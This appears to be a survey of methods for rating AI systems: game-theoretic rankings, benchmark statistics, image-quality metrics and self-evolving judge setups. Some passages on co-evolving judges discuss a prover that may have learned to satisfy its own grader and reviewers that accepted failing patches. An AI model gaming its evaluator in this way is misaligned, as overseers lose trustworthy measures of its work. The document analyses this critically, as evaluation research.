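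A defender of Nash averaging can reply that a cycle has no best player, and that each of the three Go players has an opponent that beats it. This is convincing for someone choosing a player that opponents will study and prepare for. It doesn't help someone who wants the stronger player in ordinary games, and it doesn't explain why players 2 and 3 should tie.

Small errors in the win rates can cause large changes in the scores. In a case based on an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C wins 50.1% of its games against A, the three form a cycle and all score 0. If C wins 49.9%, A beats both of the others and makes up the whole mixture, and B's score drops to −1.5. It would take about a million games between A and C to distinguish these two win rates.

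Balduzzi and colleagues prove that if no entry in the log-odds table is off by more than ε, no player can gain more than ε against the mixture calculated from it, so the mixture remains nearly unbeatable. This guarantee doesn't cover individual scores, and B's score can still jump. They mention a smoothed version of the equilibrium that is more stable, but copies would affect it again.

Lanctot and colleagues object that the equilibrium can discard most of the evidence. With the eight Atari programs, it gave weight to only four of the 54 games. When they added the human and random players, it again used four games, but only Breakout was in both sets. Rainbow tied for first with three other programs in the original test, even though it outscored each of the other seven on most games. Lanctot and colleagues found the same problem with 25 language models on the eight tasks of AgentBench. The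 equilibrium put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, which few users would do. Web shopping was the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first, and GPT-4 ended up tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Balduzzi and colleagues accept much of this. They call Nash averaging "a harsh master" and say that users may have good reasons to prefer other weights. But plain averages also depend on who is in the pool. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Deviation Ratings* with players that mix rock, paper and scissors in different proportions. In their variant of the game, the plain average put rock first when the mixtures were evenly spread, and scissors first when most of them were close to paper. As with the tracker and the sprinter, the equilibrium is the better guide only if opponents will look for a weakness.

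### Alternatives to Nash averaging

*α-Rank* replaces the equilibrium with a simulated evolutionary process. Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, designed it for games with any number of players. In the simplest case, everyone in a population uses the same strategy until a mutant with a different one appears, which either dies out or takes over. As *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) sets out, the chance that it takes over is

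ρ = (1 − e^(−α·Δf)) / (1 − e^(−α·m·Δf))

where Δf is the mutant's advantage in payoff, m is the population size and α is the strength of selection. With a large α, a worse strategy almost never replaces a better one, as *α^α-Rank* (2019) notes. A strategy's score is the share of time that the population spends on it in the long run.

In rock-paper-scissors, the population keeps moving around the cycle and spends a third of its time on each move. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a paper about a software library for games research, says that α-Rank can rank players that form a cycle, unlike Elo, and remains practical to compute in general games, unlike methods based on Nash equilibria. But α-Rank lacks Nash averaging's protection against copies. With a second rock and a very large α, the population leaves scissors twice as fast, because either rock can replace it. The population then spends 40% of its time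 on paper and 20% on each of the other three players. As with Elo, paper's score rises and scissors' score falls, although neither player has changed.

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst, so nobody has to put Atari scores on a common scale. Of the nine voting rules they tested, they prefer *maximal lotteries*. For each pair of agents, this rule counts how many more tasks rank the first above the second than the reverse. It then finds the equilibrium mixture of the game with these margins as payoffs. Duplicating an agent doesn't affect the result, but users can duplicate the tasks they care about to give them more weight. The drawback is that a narrow win on a task counts as much as a huge one.

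All nine rules ranked Rainbow first on Atari and GPT-4 first on AgentBench. Lanctot and colleagues also tested how well rankings predicted results in Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation, using 31,049 games between people. A full table of payoffs for all 52,958 players would have more than 10^32 entries, so Nash averaging and α-Rank can't be used here. Among the voting rules, approval and Copeland predicted players' places better than Elo did, and Borda predicted them worse. The test didn't include maximal lotteries, so the result doesn't support that rule in particular.

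### Games between models and prompts

Comparing language models requires choosing at least two models and a prompt for them to answer. If one player chooses prompts only to make models fail, the hardest prompts dominate. Marris and colleagues instead reward that player for choosing prompts that reveal large differences between the two models. The game is then no longer zero-sum, and it may have many Nash equilibria, which are hard to compute and can give different ratings.

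*Deviation ratings* avoid this problem by using a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which a referee draws a choice for all sides at once and no side would gain by committing to one fixed choice in advance. A model's rating is the average change in payoff for a side that committed to that model, so it can't be above 0. There may be many such equilibria too, so the algorithm makes the highest rating as low as possible, fixes the ratings that can't go any lower, and repeats the process for the rest. This gives a single set of ratings, and Marris and colleagues prove that copies have no effect on them. In a two-player zero-sum game, the ratings differ from Nash averages only by a constant.

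Marris and colleagues tried this on August 2024 results for the 18 tasks of LiveBench, a set of tests for language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place, each because of different tasks. Claude was strong at generating code, for example, and Gemini at summarising.

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a similar game in which a "king" and a "rebel" each pick a model, and the rebel loses if both pick the same one. They select one equilibrium with a measure of entropy that treats copies as a single choice. They tested the method on 17 models and 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Gemini's Elo rank had dropped considerably by 250 copies, but it still ranked first under the equilibrium ratings with 500. This is good evidence that the method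 resists copies, but not that Gemini was the best model, because it was also the judge and, as Liu and colleagues warn, may have favoured its own answers.

They also simulated developers trying to maximise a rating. Each simulated model had a level of ability in each of several skills, and each prompt tested some mixture of them. With Elo, new models kept improving at whichever skill was most common in the original prompts, while with equilibrium ratings they improved at different skills in turn. The simulation supports the argument about incentives, though real developers also have other goals.

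The main methods differ in what they keep:

| Method | Do copies of a player change other players' scores? | Does the size of a win count? | Can it handle more than two sides? | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash averaging of players | No | Yes | No | 0 |
| α-Rank | Yes | Hardly, if α is very large | Yes | 1 (a share of time) |
| Maximal lotteries | No | No | Yes, if each game gives a ranking | 1 (a probability) |
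| Deviation ratings | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |

None of these scores can keep rising as a whole field of players improves. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) estimates separate equilibria for different contexts, so a model can be rated strong in mathematics and weaker elsewhere. On RouterBench, its estimates of how often each model should win in each domain largely agreed with an approximation of the true values. The method could reduce the problem of a few tasks deciding everything, but it compares models with one another in each context and doesn't measure change over time.

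Marris and colleagues used a separate measure to test whether their ratings led to progress. They started with eight random strategies for each side of a game and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. At each step, they calculated the population's distance from an equilibrium of the full game, which includes strategies missing from the population. In a zero-sum game, selection by plain averages and selection by deviation ratings both reduced this distance. In a game that wasn't zero-sum, only selection by deviation ratings did. The calculation goes through every possible course of play, so it works for small games but not for Go or for conversations with a language model.

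## What makes a frozen external reference reliable, and when does it stop working?

A *frozen reference* is a fixed set of opponents, tests or judges that takes no part in training or selection. The human-written Core War programs used to measure generality are an example. Unlike a Nash average, a score on such a reference can rise when every system in a field improves, and it allows comparisons between systems that never met. The score is a reliable guide to progress only under four conditions:

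- The reference stays the same, including its time limits and its graders.
- Nobody trains on it or uses its scores to choose between versions of a system.
- It covers the abilities in question.
- It leaves room above the current score.

It also needs enough tasks for a real difference to stand out from luck.

### How large must a difference be?

If a system passes a share p of n tasks, and the tasks are a random sample of those it might face, the standard error of its pass rate is

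SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If two systems' results are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE1² + SE2²). A difference smaller than about twice that could easily be luck.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of jobs done through a computer's command line, and AutomationBench-AA consists of office workflows. The last column applies the formula:

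| Test | Tasks | Astra | Fable 5.1 | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 59.1% | 52.0% | 7.1 points | 8.6 points |
| AutomationBench-AA, workflows fully completed | 657 | 41.6% | 32.1% | 9.5 points | 2.6 points |

The gap on AutomationBench-AA is 3.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck, but the gap on Terminal-Bench is less than one standard error. Artificial Analysis ran each of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks three times. Even if all 198 attempts were independent, the standard error would be 5.0 points and the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors. Both models attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might show whether the difference is real with less data. In its own tests on Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI got 57.9% for Astra and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, a lead of about 2 points, compared with 7 in Artificial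 Analysis's tests.

Differences of this size also appear when two organisations test the same model. The research group Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, with its own results. For Llama 4 Maverick, the developer reported 69.8% and Epoch measured 67.0%, a gap of one standard error.

Small differences take a lot of tasks to detect. For two systems that each pass about half their tasks, a 2-point difference reaches two standard errors only with about 5,000 tasks.

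### Tests that change or wear out

A test can change even if its questions don't. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 5.5% on a set of browser vulnerabilities with a limit of 300 turns per task, and 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Changing the graders can also affect scores. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the language models that grade three of its tests and updated a fourth test. Most models' overall scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points. Keeping the old graders isn't always possible. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company had to replace two earlier that year after their providers retired them.

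A frozen test can stop being an independent check once developers use its scores to choose between systems. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a system, all with a true pass rate of 50%, and keeps whichever scores highest on a 66-task test. If the versions' results are independent, the winner's expected score is about 2.5 standard errors too high, which is 15 points. With 657 tasks, it is still 5 points too high. The winner is no better than the other 99 and should score about 50% on new tasks. Versions of one system usually succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, so the real inflation is smaller, but it builds up over many rounds of selection. It can also build up when no single developer tests many versions, if researchers keep adopting each other's methods because they scored well on the same test.

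Training on the test does more damage, because a system can learn the answers. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions or answers private for this reason. In September 2026, it doubled the weight of such tests in its overall index to 40%, and soon afterwards raised it to 45% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Secrecy makes it harder to train on the answers, but a developer who sees the scores of several versions can still select the best one without seeing any questions.

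Finally, a test can become too easy. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's table lists Astra at 96.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the same two models score 57.9% and 19.1%. The tests measure different abilities, so the larger gap doesn't prove that the smaller one is misleading. But no system could lead Gemini 3.8 Flash by more than 4.7 points on GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis dropped that test from its index in September 2026 because models had saturated it.

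A test can also be so hard that every system scores near zero, which hides the differences between them just as loss of contact does in co-evolution.

### Opponents graded by strength

Even a large, fixed and independent set of opponents can favour one kind of player. Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2013) showed this in *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling* with the board game Othello, where players capture pieces by trapping them between their own. Each artificial player consisted of 64 weights, one for each square, and chose the move that gave the highest weighted total of its own pieces minus its opponent's.

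Jaśkowski and colleagues compared five ways of training such players. All used the same kind of mutation and selection and the same budget of a million games per run, and differed only in the opponents that determined a player's score. Some players trained against their own population, and some against a separate population of opponents, which earned offspring by telling good players from bad ones. Others faced players with randomly chosen numbers, either alone or mixed with evolving opponents. Jaśkowski and colleagues ran each method 120 times and tested the final champions in two ways. In one test, each champion played 50,000 games against new random players. In the other, the champions of each method played those of the other four:

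| Opponents in training | Score against random players | Score against other methods' champions |
|---|---|---|
| Random players only | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Separate population and random players | 86.4% | 51.3% |
| Own population and random players | 83.6% | 54.9% |
| Own population only | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| Separate population only | 80.0% | 46.2% |

Training against random players alone came first on one test and fourth on the other. To find out why, Jaśkowski and colleagues invented the *performance profile*, which plots a player's results against opponents of different strengths. They built it in three steps:

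1. They generated 500,000 random players and estimated each one's strength from 2,000 games against other random players. This took a billion games, but other researchers can reuse the results.
2. They sorted these players into 100 bins by strength.
3. They had each champion play the opponents in every bin, and plotted its average score for each bin.

Players trained only against random opponents did better against weak opponents than players trained against both their own population and random players. The order reversed once opponents' strength exceeded about 68%. Such strong opponents are rare among random players, so they hardly affect the average. None of the 500,000 random players reached a strength of 80%, whereas the champions in the tournament averaged between 80% and 86%.

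This also means that the profile can't directly show what happens in the tournament. Jaśkowski and colleagues explain the tournament result by extending the curves beyond their data. That is reasonable, since the trends are clear and the tournament result agrees with them, but it is still an extrapolation. Adding evolved players would fill the gap at the top but introduce an unknown bias. The profile also has a ceiling. Players with a more powerful design than 64 numbers might beat nearly every random opponent, and their curves would then all be flat lines near 100%.

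Players have an advantage in each test if they trained for something similar. The random test opponents were new to every champion, but the players that did best against them had trained against opponents from the same distribution. A test made up entirely of unseen opponents can therefore still be close to a method's training material.

Which method is better depends on the expected opponents, as Jaśkowski and colleagues acknowledge. Against random players, training on random opponents alone does 2.8 points better than training on the player's own population plus random opponents, but it does 5.5 points worse against the champions of the other three methods. By a rough estimate, the two break even when about a third of opponents are trained champions and the rest are random players.

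### A fixed network for judging images

Researchers who trained image generators against discriminators, in what are called *generative adversarial networks*, had to find a fixed reference because the training scores were a poor measure of image quality. The generator is commonly trained to reduce a loss of −log(D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a generated image is real. The loss is 0.69 when D is 0.5, which can happen because the images are so good that no discriminator could do better than guess, or because the images are poor and the discriminator has learned nothing.

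Researchers therefore turned to a separate, unchanging network called Inception, trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. The *Inception score*, which Salimans and colleagues proposed in 2016, is high if the network assigns each generated image to one category with high probability and the images as a whole cover many categories. The score doesn't use the real photographs that the generator is supposed to imitate. A generator that kept repeating the same 1,000 convincing pictures, one for each category, could get almost the maximum score.

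Heusel and colleagues proposed the *Fréchet Inception distance* (FID) in 2017, which does compare generated images with real ones. The calculation runs both sets through Inception and records 2,048 numbers, or features, for each image from a late layer of the network. It then finds the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set (the covariance describes how much the features vary and how they vary together). With r for real and g for generated images, the distance is

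FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(Σr·Σg)^(1/2))

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. With only one feature, the formula reduces to (μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)², where σ is the standard deviation.

The distance is now measured the same way even when the generator and the discriminator both change. But researchers have documented several ways in which it misleads, most of which result from how it works.

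The Fréchet Inception Distance compares only the means and covariances of image features. Suppose half the real photographs show cats, with a feature value of 0, and half show dogs, with a value of 2. The mean and standard deviation are both 1. A generator that makes perfect cats and slightly wrong dogs, with a value of 2.4, has a mean and standard deviation of 1.2, so its distance is 0.08. Another generator makes blends of cats and dogs whose values follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Its distance is 0, although most of its images resemble neither animal.

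The distance also depends on the number of images. Even a perfect generator scores above zero on a finite sample, because the sample's mean and covariance differ a little from the true ones. If each of the 2,048 features had a standard deviation of 1, the error in the means alone would add about 2 to the distance with 1,000 images, but only 0.04 with 50,000, so scores from samples of different sizes are not comparable. Details such as the software used to shrink the images can also change the result.

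The largest problem is that Inception's features may not cover the faults people notice first, such as a hand with six fingers, because Inception learned them to tell ImageNet's categories apart. A portrait generator can lower its distance by producing the right share of hats and neckties, which ImageNet has categories for, without making the faces more convincing. A generator that copies its training photographs also gets a distance close to zero if the test uses those same photographs as its real images.

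No single measure has replaced FID, which researchers still report alongside newer ones. Some newer measures calculate a similar distance using features from networks trained on a wider range of images, such as CLIP or DINOv2. Others use kernel distances, which can detect differences beyond the mean and covariance. *Precision* and *recall* separate two faults that a single distance combines. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of the real variety that the generator covers. For systems that generate images from text, developers also ask people to choose between two images, which has the same difficulties as other ratings based on comparisons.

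### Replacing a reference without losing the series

Replacing a worn-out test solves its problems but interrupts the record of progress, because a score of 53 on the new test can't be compared directly with 61 on the old one. The usual remedy is to score the same systems on both tests and use the results to link the scales. If those systems average 60 on the old test and 48 on the new one, adding 12 to a new score converts it to the old scale. With enough systems, the link can also account for the same difference in ability producing a larger score gap on one test than on the other.

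The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shows how fast tests can change. It is a weighted average of scores on about ten tests, and none of the tests in version 4.0 (January 2026) remained unchanged in version 5.0 (October). Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 when Artificial Analysis (2026) first rated it in June, and 50 on version 4.3 in September.

Astra's scores on versions 4.1.1 and 4.3 make it possible to test a link. OpenAI published the figures below for version 4.1.1, and for the four older models they match the rounded scores that Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported:

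| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | −12.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | −12.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | −12.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | −13.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | −8.2 |

The four older models fell by 12.7 points on average. A link based on that drop would predict a score of 48.5 for Astra on version 4.3, but Astra scored 53. A link that also stretches the scale does slightly worse, predicting 48.2. Adding 12.7 points to Astra's 53 to convert it back to the old scale gives 65.7, level with Fable 5.1, but Astra actually scored 61.2 on that scale.

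Linking assumes that both versions measure the same ability, so two systems with equal scores on the old version should also get equal scores on the new one, apart from luck. The gap between Sol and Astra was 0.3 points on version 4.1.1, 4 points on version 4.2 and 6 points on version 4.3. Luck may explain part of this, but the tests had also changed. Terminal-Bench 4.0 makes up 10% of version 4.3, and Astra's 19-point lead over Sol on that test contributes almost 2 of the 6 points. The older Terminal-Bench had much less room for higher scores, since Fable 5.1 had already reached 91% on it.

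The size of the advance from Sol to Astra therefore depends on which abilities the index includes. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than Sol on long office projects but about 45 lower on GDPval-AA, a test based on tasks from 44 occupations. Version 5.0 no longer includes GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis scores Astra at 57 on a version later than 4.3, while its page on Claude Fable 5.1 lists that model at 50. Fable 5.1 was 4.5 points ahead on version 4.1.1.

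Epoch AI uses a more general kind of link. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method that joins many tests into one scale, even though few systems have taken all of them. It estimates a capability for each system and a difficulty for each test at the same time. In a typical model of this kind, a system with capability C has an expected score of

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

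on a test with difficulty D, where a describes how sharply the test separates systems. Suppose that a is 1 for two tests, one with difficulty 0 and the other with difficulty 3. A system with capability 2 would score 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. A later system with capability 3.9 would score 98% and 71%. Someone who had only the easy test would see a gain of 10 points, on a test that was nearly exhausted. Systems that took both tests reveal how far apart the difficulties are, and the hard test can then carry the series on.

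*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that capability rises linearly over time, although its method uses no information about dates or computing power. This suggests that the tests share a common trend. But like an Elo rating, the method assumes that one number per system is enough. If it were fitted to the index scores above, a single difference in capability between Sol and Astra would have to account for both a gap of 0.3 and a gap of 6, and the result would fall somewhere in between.

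Errors also accumulate when a series depends on several links in a row. If each link has an independent standard error of 2 points, a chain of four has a standard error of 4 points. Links can spread contamination too. If the overlapping systems trained on the old test's answers, their old scores are too high, and the link adds the same excess to every later score it converts. This exaggerates later systems' improvement over systems that predate the leak. The overlap should therefore include systems from before the old test became unreliable, and from more than one developer.

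Running the old systems on the new test avoids the need for a link. Artificial Analysis did this when it moved its published results to version 4.1.1. This is possible only while the old systems are available, and the oldest systems may score close to zero on a test hard enough for the newest ones.

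## How is progress measured when a language model's evaluator is trained along with it?

When a judge marks written work, a developer can easily rescore old systems by storing their answers and having each new judge mark them. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a case in which only the evaluator changed. An audit found that the evaluators of long reports had typically received about 6% of the text. When they received all of it, the score for the same reports fell from 0.92 to 0.79. The evaluator accounted for the whole 0.13 drop. If the developer had also updated the report writer in between, anyone who saw only the two scores might have blamed the writer.

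Several recent systems deliberately change the judge many times in one run. A common reason, given in *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026), is that a fixed judge becomes less useful as the solver improves, because a stronger solver produces plausible work whose errors are harder to find than a weak solver's obvious failures.

### Freezing, testing and erasing

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* sets out an explicit procedure for replacing a judge. The system keeps an archive of workspaces, each containing the prompts and code for a solver (such as a program that writes scientific papers), a judge, and a *meta-agent* that edits the workspace to create new versions. A run repeats these steps:

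1. One judge marks every solver's work for a whole epoch without changing.
2. Meanwhile, the search creates new judges and tests them on the *anchor*, a fixed set of items with known answers. These are papers with accept or reject decisions, proofs with human grades, or code changes known to be good or bad.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new judge takes over if it has a strictly higher score on the anchor. If there is a tie, the old judge stays.
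4. After a replacement, the program erases every mark that depended on the old judge. It keeps other results, such as whether a program passed its tests.
5. The program also keeps the solvers' old papers and proofs. The new judge marks them when the search returns to the solvers that wrote them.

The anchor score in step 3 is deliberately cautious. It is the 5th percentile of the plausible range for a judge's accuracy, given its results so far. A judge that gets 5 out of 5 items right scores 0.61, and one that gets 80 out of 100 right scores 0.73, so a short lucky streak isn't enough for a new judge to replace the current one.

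Erasing old marks prevents solvers from keeping an advantage they gained under a lenient judge. Suppose a lenient judge accepted 80 of writer A's 100 papers. A stricter judge then replaces it and accepts 10 of A's next 50 papers and 15 of 50 papers by a newer writer, B. If the program kept all the marks, A's acceptance rate would be 60% and B's 30%. With the lenient judge's marks erased, A's rate is 20%, below B's 30%.

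When the program replaced the judge without erasing marks, the ranking of solvers stayed close to the old one, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90. The ranking changed much more when the program did erase marks. Erasing marks also makes each solver's score noisier, which would change the ranking by itself, but the order stayed different as new marks came in. This shows that the new judge affects the ranking, but not that the new ranking is better.

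Marking old work again gives the old solver's score under the new evaluator, s(x1, e2), which is one of the scores missing from an ordinary run. To limit the amount of re-marking, the program can replace the evaluator only after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. A replacement after c evaluations means redoing at most c old marks, so a run of B evaluations redoes at most 2B marks in total.

### What a wrong choice of judge can cost

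Let Q(e) be judge e's accuracy on the whole anchor, and b(e) the estimate that the program uses. Suppose that no estimate is off by more than η. If "new" is the judge with the highest estimate and "best" is the one with the highest true accuracy, then

Q(new) ≥ b(new) − η ≥ b(best) − η ≥ Q(best) − 2η

The first and last steps follow from the limit on the errors, and the middle step holds because the new judge has the highest estimate. The bound is 2η because the chosen judge's estimate may be η too high while the best judge's is η too low. For example, if η is 0.03, a judge with a true accuracy of 0.75 might get an estimate of 0.78 and replace one with a true accuracy of 0.80 and an estimate of 0.77. True accuracy would then fall by 0.05, which is within the bound of 0.06.

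The old judge is always among the candidates, so a single replacement can't lower anchor accuracy by more than 2η. But the bound allows the same loss each time, so ten replacements could in principle lower it by 0.60. If the program tests every candidate on the whole anchor, η is zero and accuracy rises with every replacement, so a displaced judge can never return.

The bound covers only the judge's accuracy on the anchor papers, so a judge could get better at marking those while getting worse at marking the newest machine-written papers from the solvers.

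### Scores that apply only within an epoch

A program's test results mean the same thing throughout a run, so coders from different epochs are directly comparable. Only the current judge scores paper writers and provers, so their results from different epochs aren't comparable.

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, the provers' scores drop each time the evaluator is replaced and then climb again. They drop because the program erases marks, not because the provers get worse. The researchers therefore compared epochs by taking the best writer or prover from each and scoring its work after the run with one fixed panel of judges. The value of this comparison depends on how independent the panel is.

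### Coding results

The baseline in these experiments is a similar search that never replaces its evaluator. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the best coder from the co-evolving search passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) at low reasoning effort, and the baseline's best coder passed 21 (75.0%). The 7.1-point lead is smaller than the standard error of the difference, 10.9 points.

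Both coders attempted the same tasks, but comparing them task by task wouldn't show which is better. Even if the co-evolved coder solved every task the other did and two more, its lead could easily be due to chance, because if two equally good coders differed on two tasks, one of them would solve both half the time. The lead was again two tasks at medium effort and one at high effort. On Polyglot, another programming test, the rates of 71.7% and 69.9% correspond to 119 and 116 of 166 tasks, a lead of 1.8 points with a standard error of 5.0.

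It is also unclear whether the code reviewer's marks produced the lead on DeepSWE. The search replaced the reviewer 11 times, but the winning coder appeared after only three replacements. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the failing patches, so their marks were a poor guide to which coder was better. Co-evolution may also have helped by letting the coder benefit from improvements made for the reviewer, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected both roles or code they shared.

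The last reviewer provides some evidence that a higher anchor score carries over to new work. On 337 patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19% of the failing patches, compared with 85% for its predecessors. But it also accepted only 47% of the correct patches, compared with 89%. The average of its accuracy on correct patches and its accuracy on failing patches was 64%, compared with 52% for the earlier reviewers and 50% for guessing.

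A separate experiment changed the training tasks instead of the judge. Programs designed rewards for a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk, and some searches added obstacles as they went on. The held-out task was jumping. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without them. This suggests that changing the evaluation can help, but it isn't evidence about learned judges.

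### Papers that other judges accept

For paper writing, the panel had four judges, and each marked 100 papers by each writer. One was a prompt from an earlier project, Sakana, and another came from an earlier self-improvement system, DGM-H. The baseline search had produced the third, and the co-evolving search the fourth. The last column shows how often each judge accepted papers from a held-out set written by people, half of which had originally been accepted:

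| Judge | Baseline's writer | Co-evolved writer | Human-written papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana | 1% | 5% | 13% |
| DGM-H | 12% | 40% | 25% |
| From the baseline search | 64% | 86% | 45% |
| From the co-evolving search | 10% | 31% | 32% |
| Mean of all four | 21.8% | 40.5% | 28.8% |
| Mean without the system's own judge | 25.7% | 43.7% | 27.7% |

Removing the system's own judge only reduces the lead from 18.8 to 18.0 points. The Sakana judge contributes little to this result because it rejects nearly everything and so can't separate the writers well, but the lead is more than three standard errors with each of the other two outside judges. Another writer from the same run, found with about as much search as the baseline, averages 42.0% with the three outside judges, so the lead isn't mainly due to a longer search.

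The result is therefore good evidence that these judges accept the co-evolved writer's papers more often, but weaker evidence that the papers are better. The DGM-H judge and the baseline's judge accept the co-evolved writer's papers much more often than papers by people. The writer may have overtaken the average human author in that set, but it seems more likely that the judges are too lenient towards machine-written papers. All four judges and the writers use the same language model, GPT-5.5, with different instructions, so they may share blind spots. No people marked the machine-written papers.

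The baseline's frozen judge seems to have been the Sakana prompt, which accepted 1% of the finished writer's papers. If so, the baseline's search had almost nothing to select on, much as in loss of contact. The experiment would then show that a judge that separates writers is better than one that rejects nearly everything, but not that the judge has to co-evolve. Each method was also run only once, so the standard errors leave out differences between runs.

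### Proofs and the system's own grader

Three graders marked proofs of 20 olympiad problems from 0 to 7. The co-evolved prover averaged 4.33, and IMO25, a fixed prover designed by people, averaged 4.07. If the system's own grader is excluded, the averages are 4.03 and 4.08, so the co-evolved prover no longer leads. It still beats the baseline search's prover, which averages 3.60, but 20 problems are too few to be confident about a difference of 0.43.

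The co-evolved prover's lead over IMO25 came from nearly complete proofs, which earned 6 of the 7 points. It received full marks less often than IMO25 overall, and the three graders disagreed about how often:

| Grader | IMO25 prover | Baseline search's prover | Co-evolved prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofAutoGrader, a fixed prompt | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| From the baseline search | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
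| From the co-evolving search | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

For each of the other provers, the three graders gave full marks to the same number of proofs. Their counts differed only for the co-evolved prover, as would happen if it had learned to satisfy its own grader. But that grader was also the most accurate of the three on held-out proofs with human grades, so it may have given full marks to correct proofs that the others marked down. People could settle the question by grading the disputed proofs.

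### Reusing the labels and changing the criterion

The program uses the anchor to choose judges, so the anchor isn't a frozen reference. As with any test used for selection, the judge that scores best on the same 100 papers could look several points better than it is. The cautious scoring rule guards against short tests, but it can't correct for repeated use of the same items.

To check for this, the researchers kept another 100 papers out of the search. The baseline's reviewer was right on 88% of them, the best co-evolved reviewer on 84%, and a later co-evolved reviewer on 80%. The differences are within about 1.6 standard errors, but they don't suggest that co-evolution produced a more accurate reviewer.

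The later reviewer's lower accuracy was partly intended. After a judge is replaced, the machine-written papers it had accepted form a pool, and later judges earn a reward for rejecting them. The criterion becomes

Q = (accuracy on accepted papers)/2 + (accuracy on rejected papers)/4 + (share of the pool rejected)/4

Suppose one judge is right on 85% of both the accepted and the rejected anchor papers and rejects 30% of the pool, for a score of 0.71. A second judge is right on 75% of the accepted anchor papers and 85% of the rejected ones, and rejects 80% of the pool, for a score of 0.79. The second judge replaces the first, although it is less accurate on the anchor papers, whose decisions are known.

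The paper describes the resulting reviewer as equally strict with people and machines, because it accepts 32% of human-written papers and about 30% of the co-evolved writers' papers. Equal rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody has measured that. The papers in the pool have no correct answers, so rewarding the reviewer for rejecting them assumes that most are bad. That may be reasonable, given how lenient the baseline's reviewer was, but it is a choice about how the reviewer should behave and doesn't show that the papers are bad.

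The pool also changes at each replacement, which weakens the bound. The guarantee becomes

new score ≥ old score − 2η − δ

where δ is the most that a change of pool can alter any judge's score. The pool has a weight of one quarter, so δ can be as large as 0.25. A displaced judge can also return. This happened on DeepSWE, which used a pool as well. Its 11 replacements involved only eight different reviewers, so at least three of them brought back a reviewer that had already lost its place.

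### A model that sets its own problems

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, the judge at least has to pass a test with outside answers. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed even that. They started with two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If a share p of the answers match the label, the Challenger's reward is

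1 − 2·|p − 0.5|

with a deduction for problems that resemble one another. The reward is 1 if five of the ten answers match, and 0.2 if nine do. The program then keeps problems with three to seven matching answers and trains the Solver to give the most common answer.

The Challenger's reward is highest when the Solver agrees with itself half the time. As the Solver improves, a successful Challenger writes harder problems to keep agreement near 0.5. The training score is therefore supposed to stay flat, so it can't measure progress. It also measures only agreement, so a Solver that gives the same wrong answer more often scores higher.

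Huang and colleagues tested whether the Solver had really improved by using fixed benchmarks, which neither the Solver nor the model trained with it had written. After three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model had gained an average of 7.4 points across seven mathematics tests according to the results table, or 6.5 according to the abstract. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 5.1 points according to the table.

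It is less clear how much of the gain came from co-evolution. When the larger model trained on problems from a Challenger that had no training of its own, it still achieved about two-thirds of its gain. The smaller model achieved one-third of its gain this way.

The gains also didn't last. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, performed best after the first round and then got worse. The 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds before declining. Such a decline would not show up in the training score, because the Challenger adjusts whether the Solver gets better or worse.

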